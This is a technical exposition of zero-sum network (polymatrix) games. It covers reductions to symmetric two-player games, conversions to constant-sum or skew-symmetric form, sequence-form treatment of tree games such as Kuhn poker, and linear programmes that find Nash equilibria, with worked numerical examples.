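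Daskalakis and Papadimitriou therefore add a side game for high stakes. Number the nodes from 1 to $n$ around a circle. A representative who picks node $u$ wins $M$ from the other if he has picked the next node, $u+1$, and loses $M$ if he has picked the previous one, $u-1$. With three nodes this is rock-paper-scissors. In general, the entries in the block for $u$ and $v$ become

$$M\,\Gamma_{uv}+A^{uv}_{ij},$$

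where $\Gamma_{uv}$ is 1 if $v=u+1$, $-1$ if $v=u-1$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix is still skew-symmetric, so the value is still 0.

The number of nodes has to be odd. In an equilibrium of the side game alone, the nodes before and after any given node must have equal weight. On an odd circle, steps of two eventually reach every node, so all the weights are equal. On a circle of four, a player could put half her weight on node 1 and half on node 3. If the network has an even number of players, we can add an isolated player with a single strategy.

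With the network's own payoffs included, the weights are only nearly equal. Let $a$ be the largest absolute payoff on any edge, and let $x_u$ be the total weight that one representative gives to node $u$ in equilibrium. If the other representative played for node $u+1$, he would win at least

$$M\,(x_{u+2}-x_u)-a.$$

The value is 0, so this cannot be positive, and therefore $x_{u+2}$ exceeds $x_u$ by at most $a/M$. Any two weights differ by at most $(n-1)a/M$, as we see by going around the circle in steps of two. Each weight is therefore within $na/M$ of $1/n$.

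To recover a plan for each node, divide the weights of its strategies by their total. The stakes of the side game do not distort the comparison between two strategies of the same node, since both have the same side payoff. The only error comes from the slightly unequal weights of the neighbours. It changes the payoff of each strategy in the representatives' game by at most $n\cdot(na/M)\cdot a$. A comparison involves two strategies, and the payoffs in the network are $n$ times larger, so every strategy that a node uses is within

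$$\varepsilon=\frac{2n^3a^2}{M}$$

of its best reply. Doubling the side stakes halves the bound.

For the triangle, $n=3$ and the largest payoff is the 10 that $w$ pays $v$, so the bound is $5400/M$, and a stake of 5.4 million guarantees an error of at most 0.001. The actual error can be much smaller. At $M=100$, an equilibrium gives $u$, $v$ and $w$ the weights 110/313, 101/313 and 102/313, with $u$ and $v$ choosing heads and $w$ choosing tails, and these plans are already an exact equilibrium of the network. The slightly unequal weights don't affect the plans because no player is close to indifferent. When the players have to randomise, unequal weights can shift the probabilities.

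### Rounding to an exact equilibrium

A final linear programme removes the remaining error. It keeps the strategies that each node uses in the approximate equilibrium but discards their probabilities. It then finds new probabilities that minimise a number $z$, such that each of these strategies has a payoff within $z$ of the node's best reply.

If the minimum is 0 and each node uses only strategies on its list, the new plans are an exact equilibrium. The published programme omits the condition about lists. Without it, a node could put all its weight on a bad strategy outside its list, and the other conditions would still hold.

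The approximate equilibrium shows that the minimum is at most $\varepsilon$. The minimum is also a fraction, and the size of the payoff numbers limits its denominator, so there is a smallest positive value it could take. If $\varepsilon$ is below that value, the minimum must be 0.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou make $\varepsilon$ this small by setting $M=2^{q}\cdot2n^3a^2$, which gives $\varepsilon=2^{-q}$, where $q$ is polynomial in the size of the network. The stake $M$ is exponentially large in $q$, but writing it down takes only about $q$ more binary digits than $2n^3a^2$, so the method runs in polynomial time.

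### Making every edge constant-sum

This construction requires every edge to be zero-sum. If only the network as a whole is, the representatives' payoffs need not cancel. One remedy is the conversion mentioned earlier, which makes every edge constant-sum without changing any player's total payoff. Cai and colleagues give it in a short form. Number each player's strategies, and replace $u$'s payoffs on her edge with $v$ by

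$$\hat A^{uv}_{ij}=A^{uv}_{1j}+A^{vu}_{j1}-A^{vu}_{ji}.$$

To see what the formula does, let $s_{uv}(i,j)=A^{uv}_{ij}+A^{vu}_{ji}$ be the sum of the two payoffs on the edge. Hold everyone else's strategy fixed. The payoffs on $u$'s other edges depend on $i$ but not on $j$, and those on $v$'s other edges depend on $j$ but not on $i$. Since the network's total is always zero, $s_{uv}(i,j)$ must be a function of $i$ plus a function of $j$. Therefore

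$$s_{uv}(i,j)+s_{uv}(1,1)=s_{uv}(i,1)+s_{uv}(1,j),$$

and we can rewrite the formula as

$$\hat A^{uv}_{ij}=A^{uv}_{ij}-\bigl(s_{uv}(i,1)-s_{uv}(1,1)\bigr).$$

So $u$ gives up whatever her choice of $i$, instead of strategy 1, adds to the total on the edge, and $v$ does the same for his choice of $j$. The remaining total on the edge is always the constant $s_{uv}(1,1)$.

Cai and colleagues change one player's strategy at a time to prove that the players' total payoffs stay the same. The rewritten formula gives a quicker proof. The sum of $u$'s repayments over her edges is the amount by which the network's total payoff would change if everyone played strategy 1 and $u$ then switched to $i$. The network's total payoff is always zero, so her repayments sum to zero.

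The conversion works the same way when the total is a constant other than zero. In the game with one evader and two inspectors, the evader's strategy 1 can be one of the first inspector's exits. Whenever he uses one of the second inspector's exits, the formula adds 1 to his payoff against the first inspector and subtracts 1 from his payoff against the second. The result is the earlier constant-sum description of the game.

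After the conversion, the two players' payoffs on each edge sum to a constant. Subtracting half of that constant from each player's payoff makes the edge zero-sum. This changes each player's total payoff only by a fixed amount, so the equilibria stay the same and the representatives' game applies.

One cannot use the formula to test whether a network is zero-sum. Cai and colleagues give a two-player example with these payoffs, the row player's first:

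| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | −3, 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The sums are 0, −3, 3 and 0, which satisfy the equation for $s_{uv}$, and the formula turns this non-zero-sum game into a zero-sum one. But the conversion changes the players' incentives. The row player originally prefers B whatever her opponent does, but afterwards she prefers A if he plays A and is indifferent if he plays B.

### The lawyer game

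Cai and Daskalakis also found a way to solve globally zero-sum networks without converting the edges. Their method replaces the side game with a requirement that each representative give every node the same total weight. Ilan Adler had suggested this requirement to Daskalakis and Papadimitriou in 2009 for networks with zero-sum edges.

In Cai and Daskalakis's version, the two representatives are lawyers, and each again picks a node and a strategy for it. If one lawyer uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the other uses $y$, the first earns $x^\top Ry$ and the second earns $y^\top Rx$, where $R$ is the joint payoff matrix. The game is symmetric but not generally zero-sum, and its ordinary equilibria may be unrelated to those of the network.

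A mixed strategy is legitimate if it gives each of the $n$ nodes a total weight of exactly $1/n$. When both lawyers use legitimate strategies, their payoffs do cancel:

$$x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx=0.$$

The game between the evader and his two inspectors is an example of this. Subtracting 1 from the evader's payoff in his game with the first inspector makes the network zero-sum. When he uses one of the first inspector's exits, the payoffs on each of his two edges sum to 0. When he uses one of the second inspector's exits, they sum to $-1$ on his edge with the first inspector and to 1 on his edge with the second. So if one lawyer played only for the second inspector, the two lawyers' payoffs would sum to more than 0 whenever the other played for the evader and used one of the second inspector's exits. If the lawyer gives both inspectors equal weight, the $-1$ and the 1 come up equally often and cancel.

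For the general proof, Cai and Daskalakis fix $x$ and change $y$ one node at a time. The terms that involve $y$'s plan for node $u$ add up to $1/n^2$ times the sum of all payoffs on $u$'s edges when $u$ uses that plan and its neighbours use theirs from $x$. Changing only $u$'s plan doesn't affect the payoffs on any other edge, and the network's total payoff is always zero, so the payoffs on $u$'s edges have the same sum whatever plan $u$ uses. We can therefore replace $y$'s plan for $u$ with $x$'s without changing $x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx$. Doing this for every node leaves $2x^\top Rx$, which is zero because it equals $2/n^2$ times the players' total payoff when they all use their plans from $x$.

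A restricted equilibrium is a pair of legitimate strategies from which neither lawyer gains by switching to another legitimate strategy. The symmetric ones correspond exactly to the Nash equilibria of the network. Suppose one lawyer uses $x$ and the other considers $x'$. Writing $U_u(x'_u,x_{-u})$ for node $u$'s payoff when she uses her plan from $x'$ and everyone else uses theirs from $x$, we have

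$$x'^\top Rx=\frac1{n^2}\sum_u U_u(x'_u,x_{-u}).$$

Each term depends on only one node's plan in $x'$, so the lawyer maximises the sum by finding a best reply for each node separately. Therefore $x$ is a best reply to itself among the legitimate strategies exactly when every node's plan in $x$ is a best reply to the other nodes' plans. The equal weights matter here too, because they give each node's games with different neighbours the right relative importance.

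In a two-player game, a legitimate strategy gives each seat a weight of 1/2, so the rule has the same effect as von Neumann's coin. The rule also makes the huge side stakes and the rounding step unnecessary, and a linear programme can find a restricted equilibrium directly. Multiplying a legitimate strategy by $n$ gives a vector that lists an ordinary mixed plan for every player, with each plan summing to 1.

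## How does a network of tree games reduce to one symmetric game?

Piliouras and colleagues reduced a zero-sum network of tree games to a symmetric game between two players. Each of the two chooses one vector that holds a plan for every player in the network, written in sequence form instead of as a mixed plan. If a choice is a best reply to itself in this game, its plans form a Nash equilibrium of the network.

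### The joint polytope and the joint payoff matrix

Suppose the network is consistent, so that each player $u$ has a treeplex $X_u$ with equations $E_ux_u=e_u$, $x_u\ge0$. The joint polytope is the product of all the treeplexes,

$$X=X_1\times X_2\times\cdots\times X_n .$$

The points of $X$ are the combinations $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of one plan for each player. Stacking the players' constraints gives the system $Ex=e$, $x\ge0$ that defines $X$. The matrix $E$ has $E_1,\dots,E_n$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

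The joint payoff matrix $R$ has a row and a column for every sequence of every player. The block in the rows of $u$ and the columns of $v$ is $A^{uv}$ if the two are neighbours, and zero otherwise. For three players who all meet each other,

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&A^{12}&A^{13}\\A^{21}&0&A^{23}\\A^{31}&A^{32}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now let two representatives each choose a point of $X$. If the first chooses $x$ and the second chooses $y$, the first receives $x^\top Ry$ and the second receives $y^\top Rx$. Written out, the first payoff is

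$$x^\top Ry=\sum_u x_u^\top\sum_v A^{uv}y_v ,$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. So the first representative's plan for $u$ plays against the second representative's plans for $u$'s neighbours. The representatives play each edge twice, once from each end. The diagonal blocks are zero, so their two plans for the same player never meet. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ exchanges the payoffs, which makes the game symmetric. If both representatives choose the same $x$, each receives $x^\top Rx=\sum_uU_u(x)$, the sum of all the players' payoffs in the network.

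The construction extends the lawyer game to trees. For one-shot games, Cai and colleagues use the sign given here. Piliouras and colleagues instead put a minus sign in front of every block and let the representatives minimise.

Both parts of the reduction already appeared in *Bilinear Games* (Garg, Jiang and Mehta, 2011), which studies two-player games where each player chooses a point in a polytope and the payoffs are bilinear. One of its examples is a tree game in sequence form. Another is a network of one-shot games, which the paper turns into a symmetric game with the same block matrix. Piliouras and colleagues combined the two by putting tree games on the network's edges.

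Using sequences keeps the matrix $R$ small. In the earlier ring of three Kuhn poker games, $X$ has 75 variables and 39 equations, and $R$ is a 75 by 75 matrix with 180 nonzero entries, 30 for each player on each of her two edges. With pure plans instead, the matrix would have 12,288 rows. The variant with separate entries for decision points and leaves has 252 rows but still only 180 nonzero entries.

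### A triangle whose edges are not zero-sum

In the Kuhn ring every edge is zero-sum, so $R$ is skew-symmetric and the representatives' payoffs cancel. The harder case is a network in which only the total payoff across all players is zero.

Such networks can arise even from games that are zero-sum on every edge. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) studies networks whose players meet over several rounds and whose actions influence the game's next state. To choose well, a player must add her expected future payoff to her current one, and Ma divides this future payoff among the player's edges. With three or more players, the future payoffs of two neighbours need not cancel. The game that combines current and future payoffs on an edge may therefore not be zero-sum, even if each round's payments on that edge sum to zero. The network's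 total remains zero.

A small triangle is enough to show what happens. Players $u$, $v$ and $w$ each choose H or T. In the following matrices the row is the player's own action and the column is the neighbour's, with H first:

$$A^{uv}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\-4&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^{vu}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^{uw}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

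$$A^{wu}=-(A^{uw})^\top,\quad A^{vw}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^{wv}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $v$ chooses H, the payoffs on the edge between $u$ and $v$ sum to $-3$, and those on the edge between $v$ and $w$ sum to 3. When $v$ chooses T, both sums are 0. The edge between $u$ and $w$ is zero-sum, so the three players' payoffs always add up to zero.

Each treeplex here is a single simplex, with one equation such as $x_{u:H}+x_{u:T}=1$, and $X$ is a three-dimensional cube with eight corners. If the rows and columns follow the order $u{:}H$, $u{:}T$, $v{:}H$, $v{:}T$, $w{:}H$, $w{:}T$, the joint payoff matrix is

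$$R=\left(\begin{array}{rr|rr|rr}
0&0&-2&-1&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\
0&0&-4&1&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\hline
-1&1&0&0&3&3\\
1&-1&0&0&0&0\\\hline
-\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0&0&0\\
\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&0&0&0&0
\end{array}\right).$$

The network has exactly one equilibrium, in which $u$ and $v$ choose H and $w$ chooses T. Let $p$ be the probability that $u$ chooses H. Player $v$ earns $4-2p$ from H and $2p-1$ from T. H is better by $5-4p$, which is at least 1, so $v$ always chooses H. Let $r$ be the probability that $w$ chooses H. When $v$ chooses H, player $u$ earns $-2+(r-\tfrac12)$ from H and $-4-(r-\tfrac12)$ from T. H is better by $1+2r$, so $u$ also chooses H. Player $w$ wants to differ from $u$ and therefore chooses T.

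As a point of $X$, this equilibrium is $x^*=(1,0,1,0,0,1)$. Multiplying it by $R$ gives the payoff of every action against it:

$$Rx^*=\left(-\tfrac52,\,-\tfrac72,\;2,\,1,\;-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12\right).$$

The equilibrium actions earn $-5/2$, 2 and $1/2$, which sum to zero, and each player would lose exactly 1 by switching. If one representative chooses $x^*$ and the other chooses some $x$, the second receives

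$$x^\top Rx^*=-(x_{u:T}+x_{v:T}+x_{w:H}).$$

This is negative unless $x=x^*$, so $x^*$ is the only best reply to itself.

### Why the representatives' payoffs cancel

The first step is to show that $x^\top Rx=0$ for every $x$ in $X$. The zero-sum condition covers only pure plans, which are the corners of the treeplexes, so we must extend it to randomised plans, which are the points between the corners. Piliouras and colleagues apply the condition to randomised plans without giving this step.

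When every plan except $u$'s is fixed, the total payoff $x^\top Rx$ contains no products of $u$'s own variables, because the diagonal blocks of $R$ are zero. It is therefore an affine function of $x_u$, meaning a linear function plus a constant, where the constant is what the other players earn from each other. An affine function's value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of $X_u$ is a weighted average of its corners, which are $u$'s pure plans, so if the total is zero for each pure plan, it is zero for all her plans.

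If every player starts with a pure plan, the total is zero. By this argument, player 1 can change to any plan in her treeplex and the total stays zero. Player 2 can then do the same, whatever plan player 1 now has, and so on through the network. After $n$ changes, every player has an arbitrary plan and the total is still zero.

It remains to prove the restricted zero-sum property,

$$x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx=0\qquad\text{for all }x,y\in X .$$

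In some networks this follows directly. Suppose the players form two groups with no edges inside either group, as in a two-player game. The representatives' games then split into two ordinary plays of the network. In one play, the first group uses its plans from $x$ and the second group uses its plans from $y$, and in the other play they do the reverse. The payoffs in each play sum to zero. A triangle cannot be divided this way, because two of its three players, who share an edge, would have to be in the same group. The representatives' edge games then do not correspond to any pair of ordinary plays.

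Piliouras and colleagues therefore use the exchange argument that Cai and Daskalakis gave for the lawyer game, replacing $y$ with $x$ one player at a time. The terms of $x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx$ that contain $y_u$ are

$$\sum_v\left(y_u^\top A^{uv}x_v+x_v^\top A^{vu}y_u\right),$$

which is the sum of both players' payoffs over all of $u$'s edges when her neighbours use their plans from $x$. Because the network's total is always zero, this sum does not depend on $u$'s own plan, so no replacement changes the expression. At the end it has become $2x^\top Rx=0$.

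There is a shorter proof. Since $X$ is convex, it contains the midpoint $m=(x+y)/2$, and the first step says that $m^\top Rm=0$. Expanding this gives

$$0=4\,m^\top Rm=x^\top Rx+y^\top Ry+x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx=x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx .$$

The longer argument, which exchanges one player's strategy at a time, is more general. It requires only that payoffs come from pairs of players, while expanding the midpoint requires bilinear payoffs. Kadan and Fu (2020), in *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games*, state the property for networks in which each player chooses from a convex set and the edge payoffs can be curved. The longer argument works for these networks too.

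If the network's total payoff were a constant $c$ instead of zero, the midpoint calculation would give $x^\top Ry+y^\top Rx=2c$, so the representatives would play a constant-sum game.

In the triangle, the sum of the two payoffs involves the matrix

$$R+R^\top=\left(\begin{array}{rr|rr|rr}
0&0&-3&0&0&0\\
0&0&-3&0&0&0\\\hline
-3&-3&0&0&3&3\\
0&0&0&0&0&0\\\hline
0&0&3&0&0&0\\
0&0&3&0&0&0
\end{array}\right).$$

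This matrix is not zero, so $R$ is not skew-symmetric. But $x^\top(R+R^\top)y$ equals

$$-3(x_{u:H}+x_{u:T})\,y_{v:H}-3x_{v:H}(y_{u:H}+y_{u:T})+3x_{v:H}(y_{w:H}+y_{w:T})+3(x_{w:H}+x_{w:T})\,y_{v:H}.$$

On $X$, every bracket is 1, and the four terms cancel. For example, if one representative chooses the equilibrium $x^*$ and the other chooses the opposite action for all three players, the first receives 3 and the second receives $-3$.

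Outside $X$ the payoffs need not cancel. For example, if one representative put all her weight on H for $v$ and gave $u$ and $w$ none, while the other put all his on H for $w$, she would receive 3 and he would receive 0. Kadan and Fu consider players who can choose any vectors, with no equations to satisfy. The payoffs must then cancel for every choice of vectors, and they find that the matrix corresponding to $R$ is always skew-symmetric.

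*Policy optimisation* papers use the same property in a second form. Besides the crossed payoffs, an appendix lemma in *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) covers differences between plans. In terms of $R$ it reads

$$(x-y)^\top R\,(x-y)=0\qquad\text{for all }x,y\in X,$$

which follows from multiplying out the left side. Along any direction that leads from one point of $X$ to another, $R$ thus behaves like a skew-symmetric matrix.

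### From the symmetric game to the network and back

A point $x^*$ of $X$ is an ε-symmetric equilibrium if

$$x^\top Rx^*\le x^{*\top}Rx^*+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all }x\in X .$$

To see what this means for a single player $u$, let $x$ agree with $x^*$ except in her block, where it has some other plan $x_u$. All the terms for the other players are then the same on both sides and cancel. What remains is

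$$x_u^\top\sum_vA^{uv}x_v^*\;\le\;x_u^{*\top}\sum_vA^{uv}x_v^*+\varepsilon .$$

So $u$ cannot gain more than ε by changing her plan in the network. Since the same is true of every other player, $x^*$ is an ε-equilibrium of the network.

In the representatives' game, $u$'s new plan does not change what her neighbours earn, because their plans in $x$ play against the second representative's plan for $u$, which is still $x_u^*$. The comparison therefore holds, even though the new plan does change her neighbours' earnings in the network.

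Conversely, suppose $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of the network. For any $x$ in $X$, each player $u$ earns no more from $x_u$ than from $x_u^*$ when the others use $x^*$. Adding these inequalities over all players gives $x^\top Rx^*\le x^{*\top}Rx^*$, so $x^*$ is a symmetric equilibrium.

Neither direction uses the zero-sum condition. Garg and colleagues proved the exact version (ε = 0) for every pairwise network of one-shot games. They also noted that Nash's existence proof extends to symmetric games on polytopes, so these games always have a symmetric equilibrium.

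For approximate equilibria, the converse is weaker. If each of $n$ players can gain up to ε, a representative who changes all $n$ plans at once can gain up to $n\varepsilon$. Since $x^\top Rx=0$ in a zero-sum network, the largest possible gain against $x$ is

$$\operatorname{gap}(x)=\max_{y\in X}\,y^\top Rx .$$

The maximum splits into a separate problem for each player, so the gap is the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating alone. Cai, Luo and colleagues (*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, 2025) call this sum the total gap and use it to measure how far a set of plans is from equilibrium. The gap is never negative, because choosing $y=x$ gives zero, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria.

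The triangle shows that the factor $n$ can be nearly tight. Suppose each player uses the wrong action (T for $u$ and $v$, H for $w$) with probability 0.01. Players $u$ and $w$ would each gain 0.0098 by switching back to their equilibrium actions, and $v$ would gain 0.0104. The plans are therefore a 0.0104-equilibrium of the network, but a representative could gain 0.03 by correcting all three. As the probability of a mistake shrinks, the ratio of the representative's gain to the largest single player's gain approaches 3.

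The total is exactly 0.03 because the representative who corrects everything chooses $x^*$, and by the restricted zero-sum property his gain equals what the other representative loses by playing the flawed plans against $x^*$. Each mistake loses 1 against $x^*$ and happens with probability 0.01.

### When the representatives choose different points

The two-player game can have equilibria $(x^*,y^*)$ in which the representatives choose different points. If the network is zero-sum, both $x^*$ and $y^*$ are Nash equilibria of it.

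To prove this, note first that either representative can secure a payoff of 0 by copying the other's choice, since $x^\top Rx=0$. In equilibrium each must therefore receive at least 0. Their payoffs sum to 0, so both receive exactly 0. Because $x^*$ is a best reply to $y^*$,

$$x^\top Ry^*\le0=y^{*\top}Ry^*\qquad\text{for all }x\in X,$$

and this makes $y^*$ a best reply to itself. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that $x^*$ is a best reply to itself too. In the triangle, where the network has only one equilibrium, both representatives must choose it.

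The approximate version loses at most a factor of two. If neither representative can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy at $(x^*,y^*)$, and the first one's payoff there is $g$, then the gap of $y^*$ is at most $\varepsilon+g$ and the gap of $x^*$ is at most $\varepsilon-g$, so their sum is at most $2\varepsilon$.

Without the zero-sum condition, an equilibrium in which the two representatives choose differently may not give an equilibrium of the network. Suppose a network has two players, $u$ and $v$, who each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. One representative chooses H for $u$ and T for $v$, and the other chooses T for $u$ and H for $v$. The first representative's $u$ and the second's $v$ then both play H against each other, and the other two both play T. Each representative receives 2, the maximum, so this is an equilibrium of their game. But if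 $u$ and $v$ used either representative's plans in the network, they would choose different actions, and either could gain 1 by switching.

Even in a zero-sum network, combining some players' plans from $x^*$ with the other players' plans from $y^*$ does not always give an equilibrium. In the earlier triangle of matching pennies games, the representatives can choose HHH and TTT, but THH is not an equilibrium. The third player then faces one neighbour who chooses T and one who chooses H, and neither of her equilibrium plans had to be a best reply to that combination.

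In an equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$, each plan in $x^*$ is only guaranteed to be a best reply to the neighbours' plans in $y^*$, and vice versa. We can still combine plans from $x^*$ and $y^*$ if the players split into two groups with no edges inside either group. One group uses its plans from $x^*$ and the other uses its plans from $y^*$, so every player's plan is a best reply to her neighbours' plans. A two-player game always splits this way, with one player in each group, which is one way to see why its equilibrium plans are exchangeable. The split is impossible in a triangle, because any two groups would leave two connected players together.

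The average of two equilibria, taken as whole vectors, is always also an equilibrium. The equilibria are the points $x$ of $X$ that satisfy $y^\top Rx\le0$ for every $y$ in $X$. Each of these conditions is linear in $x$, so if $x^*$ and $y^*$ satisfy them, so does every point on the line segment between them.

### A version that is truly skew-symmetric

Some results about symmetric games assume that the matrix itself is skew-symmetric. One can meet this assumption by replacing $R$ with

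$$K=\tfrac12\left(R-R^\top\right),$$

since $K^\top=-K$ by construction. For $x$ and $y$ in $X$, the restricted zero-sum property gives $y^\top Rx=-x^\top Ry$, and therefore

$$x^\top Ky=\tfrac12\left(x^\top Ry-y^\top Rx\right)=x^\top Ry .$$

The representatives receive the same payoffs from $K$ as from $R$, whatever points of $X$ they choose. The best replies and the equilibria are the same too. In the triangle,

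$$K=\left(\begin{array}{rr|rr|rr}
0&0&-\tfrac12&-1&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\
0&0&-\tfrac52&1&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\hline
\tfrac12&\tfrac52&0&0&\tfrac32&\tfrac32\\
1&-1&0&0&0&0\\\hline
-\tfrac12&\tfrac12&-\tfrac32&0&0&0\\
\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac32&0&0&0
\end{array}\right).$$

The blocks of $K$ describe a network in which every edge is zero-sum. Each player's new payoff on an edge is their original payoff minus half the sum of the two players' original payoffs on that edge. Individual payoffs can therefore change. At the equilibrium of the triangle, $u$, $v$ and $w$ earn $-1$, 2 and $-1$ under $K$, compared with $-5/2$, 2 and $1/2$ under $R$.

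The players' incentives do not change, because player $u$ gives up half of the sum of all payoffs on her edges and, by the exchange argument, this sum does not depend on her own plan. Each player in the triangle still loses exactly 1 by leaving the equilibrium.

The earlier conversion to constant-sum edges instead preserves every player's payoff. In the triangle, its constants are $-3$ between $u$ and $v$, 3 between $v$ and $w$, and 0 between $u$ and $w$. Computing $K$ does not require choosing a reference strategy for each player, and the formula applies directly to sequence-form matrices.

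The equations of $X$ are still needed to keep the representatives from neglecting players. In an ordinary matrix game on $K$, both representatives could put all their weight on $v$ choosing H. That row has no negative entries, so neither could gain by deviating.

### What changes with deeper trees

The proofs above use only three facts: treeplexes are convex, their corners are the pure plans, and payoffs are bilinear in the players' vectors. All three hold for trees of any depth, but some details that are simple in the triangle do change.

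When every treeplex is a simplex, the entries of any point of $X$ sum to $n$. Dividing by $n$ gives a probability distribution, which a representative can use to pick one row of $R$ at random, as in the lawyer game. With deeper trees, the sum varies. In Kuhn poker, if the first player always bets, their vector has four entries equal to 1, including the one for the empty sequence. If they always check and then fold, it has seven. No fixed divisor turns both vectors into probability distributions, so a representative has to choose a whole plan for each player.

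Finding a best reply also takes more work. In the triangle, one compares two entries of $Rx$ for each player. In a tree, an entry of $Rx$ counts only the leaves at which the player's sequence ends, so it omits what she could earn from later moves. Take the earlier opponent who folds to every bet and bets after every check, and suppose the first player has the King. Including the chance of the deal, her entries of $Rx$ are as follows:

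| Sequence | Entry of $Rx$ |
|---|---|
| Check | 0 |
| Bet | 1/3 |
| Check, then fold | $-1/3$ |
| Check, then call | 2/3 |

She should start from the end of the tree. Calling is better than folding, so she adds its $2/3$ to the entry for checking. Checking is then better than betting, even though betting looks better from the first two entries alone. Multiplying by $R$ once and then making one such backward pass for each player gives the gap of any point of $X$.

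The cancellation between edges now depends on the sequence-form equations. Suppose player $u$ has the first seat in two games of Kuhn poker, against $v$ and $w$, with the same stakes, and can never tell the games apart. Suppose also that $u$ receives an extra chip whenever she opens with a bet against $v$, and $w$ loses a chip whenever she opens with a bet against him. With these side payments, neither game is zero-sum, but the network still is, because $u$ must use the same betting probabilities in both games. The payments may not cancel in a particular pair of hands, since the cards can differ, but they cancel in expectation under every plan.

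The first side payment adds $1/6$ to twelve entries of $A^{uv}$, one for each deal and each answer to the bet. The second subtracts $1/6$ from the twelve matching entries of $A^{wu}$. These numbers remain in $R+R^\top$. On $X$, however, the weights for folding and calling with any card sum to 1, for $v$ as well as for $w$. The first payment therefore comes to

$$\tfrac13\left(x_{J,\text{bet}}+x_{Q,\text{bet}}+x_{K,\text{bet}}\right)$$

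whatever $v$ does, and the second comes to the same amount with a minus sign whatever $w$ does.

If $u$ could tell her opponents apart, she would have separate betting weights for the two games. She could then bet every time against $v$ and never against $w$, winning a chip per hand that no other player loses. The network would not be zero-sum, and the representatives' payoffs would no longer cancel.

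## How does linear programming find the equilibrium, and how large is the programme?

If a player knows her opponents' plans, finding her best reply is a linear programme, because she maximises a linear function over her treeplex. If their plans are also unknown, her payoff contains products of her variables and theirs. Taking the dual of her problem removes these products. The dual has the same optimal value, but the opponents' plans appear only as constants on one side of its constraints, so they can become variables while the programme stays linear.

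### The best reply and its dual

Fix the plans of player $u$'s neighbours and write $c_u=\sum_v A^{uv}x_v$. This vector has one entry for each of her sequences. Her best reply solves

$$\max\; c_u^\top x_u\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_ux_u=e_u,\; x_u\ge0,$$

and the dual programme is

$$\min\; e_u^\top w_u\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_u^\top w_u\ge c_u .$$

The vector $w_u$ has one entry for each equation of the treeplex: $w_\varnothing$ for the empty sequence and $w_h$ for each information set $h$. The entries can have either sign. Since $e_u$ has a single 1 at the top, the objective is $w_\varnothing$.

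The constraint for the sequence that ends with action $a$ at $h$ is

$$w_h\;\ge\;c_{\sigma_ha}+\sum_{h'}w_{h'},$$

where $h'$ runs over the information sets that she may reach next after taking $a$. So $w_h$ is an upper bound on what she can earn from $h$ onwards, weighted by the probability that chance and her opponents lead there. The smallest values that satisfy the constraints come from the backward pass described earlier.

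Take the first player in Kuhn poker against the opponent who folds to every bet and bets after every check. The smallest dual values are:

| Card | Facing a bet: larger of fold and call | At the start: larger of check and bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | $\max(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac23)=-\tfrac13$ | $\max(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)=\tfrac13$ |
| Queen | $\max(-\tfrac13,0)=0$ | $\max(0,\tfrac13)=\tfrac13$ |
| King | $\max(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)=\tfrac23$ | $\max(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)=\tfrac23$ |

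The last column sums to $w_\varnothing=4/3$, which is her best-reply payoff. She wins 1 by betting with the Jack or the Queen, and 2 by checking and calling with the King.

It is easy to see why the two programmes have the same value. For any plan $x_u$ and any $w_u$ that satisfies the dual constraints,

$$c_u^\top x_u\;\le\;w_u^\top E_ux_u\;=\;w_u^\top e_u ,$$

so no plan can earn more than the dual objective. The backward pass produces a plan and a $w_u$ for which the two are equal. Von Stengel also states the condition for equality, complementary slackness: a sequence can have positive weight only if its dual constraint holds with equality. In the example, the constraint for betting with the King has a slack of $2/3-1/3=1/3$, which is what she would lose by betting.

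### The programme for the whole network

Now let all the plans vary at once, and add up the players' dual objectives:

$$\begin{aligned}\min\;&\sum_u e_u^\top w_u\\ \text{subject to}\;&E_u^\top w_u\ge\sum_vA^{uv}x_v,\quad E_ux_u=e_u,\quad x_u\ge0\quad\text{for every }u.\end{aligned}$$

With the joint matrices this is: minimise $e^\top w$ subject to $E^\top w\ge Rx$, $Ex=e$ and $x\ge0$.

For a fixed $x$, the smallest possible objective value is the sum of the players' best-reply payoffs. In a zero-sum network this is the gap of $x$, which is never negative and equals zero exactly when $x$ is a Nash equilibrium. So if the network has an equilibrium, the minimum is 0 and the optimal $x$ are exactly the equilibria.

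Nash's theorem says that an equilibrium exists. Cai and colleagues, who gave this programme for one-shot games, also proved the result without using that theorem. Their proof works for trees as well. The dual of the network programme is

$$\max\;e^\top t\quad\text{subject to}\quad E^\top t\le R^\top y,\quad Ey=e,\quad y\ge0 .$$

Any feasible solution of the first programme satisfies $e^\top w=x^\top E^\top w\ge x^\top Rx=0$, and any feasible solution of the second satisfies $e^\top t=y^\top E^\top t\le y^\top R^\top y=0$. Both programmes have feasible solutions, because we can pick any plans and find $w$ or $t$ by a backward pass. Their optimal values are therefore equal by the duality theorem of linear programming, so both are 0. This proves that every zero-sum network of tree games has an equilibrium.

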